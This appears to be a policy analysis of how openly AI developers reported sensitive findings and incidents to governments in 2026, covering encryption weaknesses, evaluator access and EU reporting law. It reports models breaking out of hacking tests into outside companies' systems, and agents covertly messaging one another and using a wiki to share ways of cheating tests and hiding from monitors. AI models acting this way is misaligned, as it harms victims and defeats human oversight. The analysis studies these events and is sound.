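In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, a more sensitive matter than a jailbreak. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that both companies and, to a lesser extent, Google informed the NSA and CAISI. The NSA then reportedly asked them to stop the research.

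### What the models found

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks the bank's identity and the two computers agree on a secret key, over a line that anyone could be tapping. This is safe because some calculations are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. RSA, one of the two most common methods, relies on the difficulty of finding the primes that were multiplied to make a huge number. The other relies on a similar one-way calculation with points on an elliptic curve. A large enough quantum computer could reverse both, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics.

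In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics and have always existed, so fixing one program's code will not remove them. The companies also said that the post-quantum standards do not have these flaws and that the public faces no immediate threat. They did not name the affected methods.

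Such a weakness is often a shortcut that still leaves an attack impractical. In an invented example, the best known attack on an encryption method takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps, and a model finds one that takes 2<sup>100</sup>. The new attack is about 270 million times faster, and a cryptographer might call the method broken. But a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to recover one key, so the danger is that further shortcuts may follow.

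VandeHei, who does not identify his sources, writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA, remained unbroken. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

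Outsiders suspect, without confirmation, that the secret finding involves elliptic curves. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's advice that the finding may be an attack on 256-bit curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

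Anthropic added to the confusion on November 30 by publishing research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers found the research interesting but not a threat to encryption in use, and the companies said the private findings were unrelated to it.

### The NSA's two interests

The NSA protects the government's classified networks and also breaks other countries' codes. It needs to hear about a flaw in common encryption to defend those networks, but it may also be able to use the flaw to read foreign messages. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose such a flaw or keep it secret. Soghoian, a long-standing critic of the agency, argues that the process favours secrecy.

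He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. If it did, the developers' reports meant it might soon lose a private advantage, which gave it a selfish reason to want their research stopped. If it did not, it could still have wanted a pause to keep the methods from foreign spies. So the request alone is weak evidence of the agency's motive.

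The NSA's public warning is better evidence that it wanted to protect people. On December 2 the NSA advised the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance told them to find and remove several older methods, including some that commonly secure websites. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit the flaws would have had little reason to draw attention to them. But an agency can want both to protect people and to exploit the flaws, since replacing encryption takes years and recorded messages can still be read if the agency later breaks the method that protected them.

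### From private talks to a public warning

VandeHei dates the conversations between the companies and the government to the summer. One of Anthropic's models had found a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed security standard, and Anthropic showed that work to the government before publishing it in July, so some of the conversations may have been about HAWK.

According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, Anthropic had held off on AI-powered cryptography research since October, and Google nearly stopped its own in November. The sources said that OpenAI had also paused and that all three companies had acted at the NSA's request. Faisal relays a New York Times report that the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it.

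The government first acknowledged the disclosures on December 2, when the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office jointly confirmed that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, endorsed the call to upgrade. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the developers had expected.

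NIST, the civilian agency responsible for encryption standards, was less forthcoming. Its short statement on December 3 did not seem to Soghoian to address the private findings at all (NIST, 2026). CAISI is part of NIST, so if VandeHei is right, at least one office there already knew of the findings. NIST may not have been free to say more.

By then bitcoin had plunged and rumours were spreading that AI could break any code. OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint statement on December 5, and the White House promoted it alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes this as a coordinated attempt to calm people after a week of mixed messages.

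The joint statement is the best evidence that the companies volunteered the findings, because they put their names to it and the government had already confirmed the disclosures. It is weaker evidence of how candid they were. They said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses, but they are keeping the exact discovery dates secret, so outsiders cannot check this. The statement names only "the US government" as the recipient, and no public account establishes whether the NSA or CAISI heard first, so the case does not show which of them the developers trusted more.

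### The disputed request to stop

Several news organisations reported the pause, although they may have shared some sources. Reuters' sources said all three companies had stopped, but VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had. Anthropic's lattice papers appeared during its reported pause, which suggests either that the company had finished that work earlier or that the pause did not cover everything.

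On December 8 the NSA responded that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). It could have asked them to halt that research and still believed it was not slowing technology in general.

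OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do code-breaking research and "who sees what when". His quoted remarks do not mention a pause, but they suggest that the government had claimed some control over the work, which makes it more likely that there was a request.

The NSA has also shared proposed rules with the companies, according to Reuters' sources. People in the AI industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would get a "first look" at significant findings. Another proposal would limit commercial users' ability to use AI to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

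### The public release of the HAWK attack

Anthropic had been much more open about the HAWK attack in July. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and NIST was considering it as a post-quantum standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours. For a small version of the scheme, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million.

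Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to "US government and industry partners". On July 28, it published its paper and demonstration code and sent the attack to NIST's public mailing list. Some part of the government therefore learned of the attack before the public did. But Anthropic did not say which agencies received copies or when, so it is unclear whether the NSA was among them or whether any agency heard before HAWK's designers.

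| | HAWK attack | Weaknesses announced in December |
|---|---|---|
| What it affects | A proposed standard that nobody had deployed | Some encryption in current use |
| Who heard before the public | HAWK's authors in June; government and industry partners on unknown dates | The US government, reportedly including the NSA and CAISI |
| What the companies published | The full method and working code | No method, algorithm or exact discovery date |
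| Reported response | No known request to stop | A request to pause the research |

The difference in secrecy probably reflects the danger of publishing each attack more than any change in Anthropic's view of the NSA. Publishing the HAWK attack harmed no users, and other researchers could learn from it. A cryptographer explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that it was also easy to check, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Publishing an attack on encryption in daily use could help criminals long before everyone had replaced that encryption.

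In its July post, Anthropic asked how researchers should respond if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world impact, and it wanted academics, government and industry to help answer. When it later found weaknesses in encryption that people were using, it consulted the government closely about what to disclose, but academics appear to have had less say. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He argues that officials should brief cryptographers and let them speak.

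### Why the companies came forward

If VandeHei is right, developers told the NSA about these findings themselves, apparently without being asked. The hypothesis that intelligence ties reduce candour predicts instead that they would be reluctant to tell CAISI about findings this sensitive, because the NSA might hear of them.

The most likely reason for reporting the flaws to the NSA is its expertise. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. It could judge how serious the flaws were and start protecting government networks. No developer has publicly given this reason, but probably no other office could have done as much with the information.

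The companies also had much to gain. They depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and they are now moving up their own switch to post-quantum methods, from several years away to the first half of 2027. They need banks, browser makers and customers to switch with them, and an NSA warning carries more weight than a company's. Early disclosure also gave them a chance to influence what the government announced and when.

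Silence would have been risky, as in the earlier example of a flaw that customers could discover. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently, so each had reason to expect that a rival might report something similar. The case is therefore weak evidence of what developers do with findings that nobody else is likely to make.

The public also learned of these disclosures only because the government wanted people to change their encryption. The talks had reportedly stayed secret for months, so developers may have volunteered or withheld other findings without outsiders knowing.

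### What the next discoverer would have to weigh

A company that finds the next weakness now has reason to expect that reporting it will bring restrictions. Anthropic has lost nearly two months to the pause, one of Reuters' sources said, adding that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the damage, because the pause covered cryptography, not model development in general. But the pause could still matter to a researcher whose best work has stopped.

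The proposed clearances could be worse for foreign staff. One source told Reuters that some cryptographers from other countries might find their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Developers would have to seek exemptions or reserve the research for American employees. A foreign researcher with a promising result would then have a personal reason not to tell the company, even if the company wanted to be open.

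Google reportedly told the government less than the other two developers did, yet it also stopped its research, which makes it less clear that candour brought on the pause. Once one developer has reported a dangerous capability, its rivals may gain little by staying silent. A company that believes it alone has made a discovery may have more reason to stay silent, because its report could start a pause that would not otherwise happen.

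Such a company could also avoid the dilemma by not looking for weaknesses. If the NSA sees every significant finding first, a cautious manager may cancel an experiment that could produce one. The developer could then be fully candid but would have less to report, and officials would lose the early warning that made these disclosures valuable.

Critics doubt that a pause would protect anyone for long. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters, and technology companies and independent experts have also insisted research controls would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

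There is still a case for a short pause. The NSA says foreign intelligence services are targeting the companies' research and staff. Spies cannot steal a method that nobody has developed. A pause of a few months could also give operators time to replace the most exposed systems. The case weakens the longer the pause lasts, since foreign developers' models keep improving.

VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He gives no names, dates or sources. Some of these could be known cases, such as the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 or the delay to GPT-5.6. If there were others, some companies have lost a launch after showing the government a model early, which would usually hurt them far more than a pause in cryptography research.

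## Break-ins by AI models during tests and who was told

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each had to admit that models under test had reached the open internet and broken into other organisations' computers. The models were attempting hacking exercises and went outside the exercises to complete them. This was more embarrassing to admit than finding a flaw in encryption, which makes a developer look capable.

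Victims, police and journalists can learn of a break-in independently, so outsiders can work out when some of the steps happened. A break-in also leaves transcripts of the model's actions and written reasoning, which the developer can hand over, edit or withhold.

### Who heard and when

Hugging Face, a platform where developers store AI models and data, announced on July 16 that an intruder had entered its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to trace the break-in to its own models, according to its August technical report. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21.

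OpenAI also briefed the Trump administration before the announcement, according to an unnamed source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). The White House could have known only a day or so before the public, because OpenAI did not make the connection until July 20. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) identifies one official who knew, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, but the FBI would not tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had reported the matter. None of these accounts names CAISI or the NSA among those informed.

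OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began searching 141,006 test runs on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. On July 27 they notified the three victims and Irregular, the security company whose test environments had internet access by mistake. Anthropic reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. It published its account on July 30.

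That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material to show METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and this led it to a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, and said it had notified everyone affected.

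Much less is on record about Meta. A spokesperson confirmed on August 5 that a Meta model had hacked another company, according to a CNN report carried by ABC7 San Francisco, *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular and promised a report once it had finished investigating (Ortutay, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026).

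Google's case became public when The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May, again during tests by Irregular. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that Google confirmed the details and that the models reportedly took no information. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, writes that the testing partner's misconfiguration caused this case too.

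| Developer | When it happened | When the company found it | Whom it told first | When the public learned | Logs that outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 11–13 at Hugging Face; earlier warning signs from May | July 19; linked to Hugging Face on July 20 | Hugging Face on July 20; the White House before the announcement, exact time unknown | July 21 | METR and Redwood Research: about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
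| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | July 24 | Victims and Irregular, July 27 | July 30 | METR: wide access under a signed agreement; the public: one transcript |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August or early September | Unknown | September 9 | METR: covered by the same agreement |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August 5–6 | Unknown |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | Mid-September | Unknown |

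### Late detection

Only the time between a company learning of a break-in and announcing it can show a lack of candour. Counting from July 11, OpenAI took eight days to learn of its break-in and two more to announce it. Anthropic took roughly three months to learn of the earliest of its first three incidents, and another six days to announce it.

Anthropic's fourth incident is less clear. The company took about seven months to find it, then at most 39 days to publish it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, mentions only three Anthropic incidents. By then staff had found the transcripts that contained the fourth, but they may not have finished reading them. The same post gives a reason for the seven-month delay. Anthropic's monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and the company had generally reviewed only a sample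 of those transcripts after the fact.

OpenAI had more warning. In May its models began leaving messages for one another during training runs, which they were not supposed to be able to do. In late May an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant these findings were, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27 another alert led staff to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

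This is a real example of the strange training episode in the earlier hypothetical table. The developer in the table chose not to report the episode, but at OpenAI the information apparently never reached the people who would have decided whether to report it, so an institute without intelligence ties would not have been told either.

The week of July 5 is harder to explain this way. On July 5, security staff found that models in a hacking test had taken control of an internal software service. On July 6, OpenAI told the service's developer, JFrog, about the flaw. On July 9, it released GPT-5.6, after weeks of work with the government on that model. OpenAI's report doesn't name any government body that the company told about the takeover, and a company worried about another delay would have had a motive to keep quiet. But OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, which suggests that its staff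 thought they had fixed an ordinary software problem. A company that understood the danger and was hiding it from officials would be unlikely to run the same tests again so soon.

### The price of admitting it

OpenAI could not have kept its part in the Hugging Face break-in secret for long, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation when the two companies compared notes on July 20. That makes OpenAI's openness with the White House weaker evidence of candour. It is still some evidence, because Kratsios heads one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6, a version of which took part in the break-in.

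Anthropic could more easily have stayed silent, since the victims it reached had noticed nothing. Suppose, with invented figures again in millions of dollars, that admitting the break-in costs such a company 20 in lost reputation. Hiding it costs nothing unless the story comes out, in which case the company loses 60, because customers also blame it for the concealment. Hiding is cheaper as long as the chance of exposure is below 20 ÷ 60, or one in three. The expected cost of hiding is 6 if that chance is 10 per cent, but it rises to 30 if the chance is 50 per cent, and the company then does better to admit the break-in.

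OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements probably raised that chance for everyone else. Irregular had worked for Anthropic, Meta and Google, so once Anthropic alerted it on July 27, its other clients could expect it to recheck their tests too. Anthropic also publicly urged other developers to review their tests, which made it harder for a company to claim that it hadn't thought to look. Meta's confirmation came nine days after Irregular heard from Anthropic. Google's came in September, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused Google in its headline of having "kept it quiet for months". Whether that is fair depends on when Google found out, which is unknown.

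Disclosure did not protect the other developers from criticism. Three days after OpenAI's first announcement, leaders of other companies were already pressing it for more, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). Within days, two members of Congress, one from each party, had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let officials order developers to shut down dangerous models, according to a report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI's fuller account in August drew more criticism. Its admission about the spring led to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a worse headline than a shorter report would have produced.

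Disclosing a break-in can also advertise a model's abilities. An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* joked that Anthropic was boasting of three victims to OpenAI's one. Anthropic did compare itself favourably with OpenAI in July, when it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in its models' behaviour. In September it withdrew that judgement, said it had relied too much on the models' stated reasons, and described their behaviour as reckless. That correction is better evidence of candour than the July announcement because it made the company look worse and no victim or journalist had forced it, although METR was about to read the same transcripts.

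Legal risk also shaped what companies shared. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers. American companies often hire investigators this way because it can help keep the findings out of later lawsuits. There is no evidence that the lawyers held back a particular log, but a company facing claims from several victims has good reason to control its records, whoever asks for them. Anthropic gave a different reason for caution, saying it could not yet release more transcripts without exposing the organisations its models had attacked.

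These pressures can all exist without an intelligence agency. The victims, the testing company and reporters are the most likely to expose a break-in, and a leak from an institute would add little to the risk of exposure. A tie could even encourage disclosure if a developer believed that a signals intelligence agency might detect the attack on its own. The companies also had no clear official channel to avoid. The August testing framework had no process for reporting such incidents publicly, and in September Axios noted that Congress had passed no law on how to report them.

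### What the outside reviewers could read

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access, which was deep but narrow. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI attested were unredacted, and a large collection of messages the models had exchanged. When they complained about gaps in the data, OpenAI twice invited them back and supplied more.

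OpenAI also decided what the reviewers could investigate. It excluded the warning signs from training in May, the later attack on its own systems, and the way its staff had handled the response. Fortune (2026) reported that the permitted period was July 7 to 13. METR states that the period began on June 26, though nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the basic terms of the review. It also limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning to protect its intellectual property, whereas the private version contained more than 100.

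OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, restricted what METR could publish, even though METR is a private reviewer with no tie to the NSA. If OpenAI had imposed the same limits on CAISI, an observer might have blamed the NSA's membership of the TRAINS Taskforce.

METR also acknowledged that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any reviewer that depends on developers' goodwill, including AISI and CAISI, faces the same problem.

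Investigators with access to logs may also struggle to analyse them. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI for this, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught errors in its work and expected that others remained. A government institute that asked for the same files would need similar tools and weeks of staff time.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader on paper. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend. Anthropic also published the transcript of its most serious case. It had promised in July to do so within a week, but its September post describes the release as new, which suggests the transcript was about a month late.

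It is unknown whether CAISI received logs from any of the four companies. If METR received them and CAISI did not, that would fit the idea that developers avoid institutes with intelligence ties. But METR publishes its terms of access, while officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing, so outsiders would probably learn of a transfer to METR but not of one to CAISI.

### The incident at AISI

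The AISI test mentioned earlier, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, also involved an OpenAI model. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28. They stopped the tests within an hour and found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs over the previous few days. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

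AISI had run the tests on its own systems, so it did not need to ask for the logs. It warned GitHub, the software platform involved, before publishing, and named both developers on August 4, a week after the discovery. It also admitted that it had left internet access open without reconsidering the risk as models improved, had set up some of the tasks wrongly, and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live.

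A government institute with links to GCHQ had publicly reported that a developer's model tried to deceive people, which is close to the outcome that a developer afraid of bad publicity would fear. The damage came through open publication, not through a private channel to an intelligence agency. Neither company attacked AISI for it. Ortutay reports that Anthropic said it was grateful for the work, while OpenAI stressed that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. The same day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed in its own post that two outside testers had found incidents involving its models.

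Anthropic afterwards paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them by August 31 under stricter conditions, including no internet access by default and live monitoring. It asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept these conditions, and its own incidents had involved a private company's tests. AISI's loss of access in August therefore does not by itself suggest distrust of GCHQ.

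An institute that runs its own tests therefore gets the logs of those tests whether or not the developer is candid, but they don't show what happens inside the company. For example, the messages at OpenAI first appeared in internal training runs, and the July attack grew out of tests in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of copies of its models at once.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

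On October 9, about six weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

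The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Without seeing the messages and policies, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers disclosed something they should have protected or did their work in a way managers disliked. The two accounts also partly overlap, because a company can sincerely want METR's review and still punish an employee for going beyond what it approved.

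Whichever account is right, the dispute is evidence of a general limit on candour. A developer's formal agreement with an evaluator does not specify what each employee may say, and an employee who guesses wrong can lose their job. This matters most for findings that nobody has requested. A manager can approve a list of transcripts in advance, but an engineer who notices something odd during a call has to decide on the spot whether to mention it. Even if OpenAI was right about the three, its remaining staff had more reason after October to check with a lawyer before speaking.

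The case cannot show that an intelligence tie made OpenAI less open, because METR has no such tie. It also doesn't show how OpenAI treats employees who talk to AISI or CAISI. The company might be stricter about those conversations because the institutes can pass information to other agencies, or more relaxed because the institutes are part of a government and better at keeping secrets. If an OpenAI researcher later refused to answer a question from CAISI, the dismissals would make the reason harder to identify, because the rules that applied to METR could explain the refusal just as well as fear of the NSA.

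Anthropic's agreement with METR, signed before the dismissals, addressed this problem by permitting employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The permission covers only one investigation by one private organisation, so an Anthropic engineer who wanted to tell CAISI about something unrelated would need separate permission.

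## Disclosure required by law in the European Union and California

Developers gave information to METR, AISI and CAISI voluntarily. In the European Union and California, the law requires developers of the most capable models to report certain things to two civilian bodies, the European Commission's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services. If intelligence ties make developers guarded, these bodies might learn more than AISI and CAISI do. But they would also learn more if developers feared a fine.

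### What the AI Office must receive

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Article 55 requires these developers to test and secure their models, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office can also demand documentation of how a developer designed and trained a model.

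The duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. The EU has kept the original dates for these duties but has since postponed other parts of the Act. For example, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives December 2027 as the new start date for assessing how some high-risk systems affect fundamental rights.

The Act doesn't specify what the reports must contain. That detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

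| Document | Main contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | How the company assesses risks and decides which are acceptable | Five business days after the company adopts it |
| Model report | The model's abilities, an outline of its training method and data, test results, and the reasons for releasing it | By release in the EU, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report |
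| Serious-incident report | What happened, the likely cause and the planned response | Two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but the Code's deadlines do not bind it, so it only has to avoid "undue delay".

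The model report covers how developers train their models, a subject on which AISI's researchers reportedly receive no information. If the signatories have complied, a body without intelligence ties has learned something that AISI, which has such ties, has not. This is only weak evidence that ties to GCHQ make developers less candid, because European law requires them to disclose the information and British law does not.

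The Code also lets signatories leave out of a model report anything that their countries' national security laws require them to keep secret. An American developer might therefore have to omit the NSA's classified assessment of its model. The developer would then be less candid with the EU because of an American intelligence agency, even if it was willing to share the assessment.

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the Act never mentions near misses, while the Code treats them as a reason to reassess a company's framework or update a model report. The AI Office may learn of a near miss this way, but the Code sets no deadline for reporting the event itself.

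### Confidentiality and its limits

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps apply the law, to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. This is close to a purpose limitation, and it is binding law, whereas companies were not allowed to copy the American framework of August 2026.

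However, the protection has gaps. Article 78 lets authorities exchange information and warnings with one another, and lets the Commission share confidential material with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. It does not explicitly forbid passing information to an intelligence agency. Outside experts may also see some material. The AI Office consults a scientific panel whose members mostly work in academia and have all signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission.

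The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, and it does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that built a system solely for a European intelligence service would therefore not have to report on it under the Act.

More importantly for candour, Article 78 does not separate safety reporting from enforcement. The AI Office both receives the safety reports and investigates breaches of the Act, so a developer that reports its own mistake is telling the body that may recommend a fine.

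### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they began. It can demand information, evaluate a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information.

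The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in Europe, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

The first known incident report of this period concerned a German wiki. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over the wiki, a mostly dormant site about programming, and used it for about two months to exchange advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Reuters revealed this in early September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It confirmed the incident on September 5,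 and two days later the Commission said it had received a report.

The Commission would not say when it received the report. If OpenAI filed it before the Reuters article, the law required the company to tell the Commission something it was keeping from the public. If OpenAI filed it afterwards, the journalists probably prompted the disclosure. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that outside researchers, rather than any official monitoring, found the agents' posts.

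OpenAI may not have been obliged to report the episode. Hennis, a compliance consultant, notes that nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and no serious property damage is known. The Code makes it easier to report in doubtful cases, because signatories accept that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

OpenAI was less forthcoming with Congress. Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman from New York, said that he and a colleague had asked the company after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. As members of the minority party, they could not compel a reply, whereas the Commission could fine the company. That difference explains OpenAI's conduct better than any intelligence tie does, although the public does not know whether OpenAI also told CAISI or AISI about the wiki.

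OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer break-ins, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. This is some evidence that developers volunteer less than officials want even where no intelligence agency is involved. However, the office's standard may have been demanding, and the documents are not public.

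By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it was still assessing their replies.

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the break-ins, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI has said that an internal model it never released was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The argument for exemption is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 two days before the attack began. If the exemption does apply, European law requires the least from developers during internal testing, which is when staff are most likely to notice something strange.

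### Europe's wait for Mythos

The Commission had to wait much longer than AISI for Anthropic's most capable models. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic declined in early May 2026 to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about Claude Mythos Preview because the invitation came at short notice. Soon afterwards OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that officials publicly asked Anthropic for something similar.

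Anthropic agreed at the end of May to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations testing Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The American export controls followed less than two weeks later. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that on July 1, the day after the controls ended, the Commission confirmed that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access".

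ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, finally had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 by September 10. The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which was then a week old.

| Model | AISI | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access in April | ENISA invited in late May; no sign that it ever used this version |
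| Claude Mythos 5, June 9 | Safeguards of its public version, Fable 5, tested before launch; Mythos 5 itself tested by late July | ENISA by September 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | Probably before release | ENISA by September 10 |

All of this access went to ENISA. There is no public record of the AI Office itself testing any of these models in 2026.

### Why the EU waited

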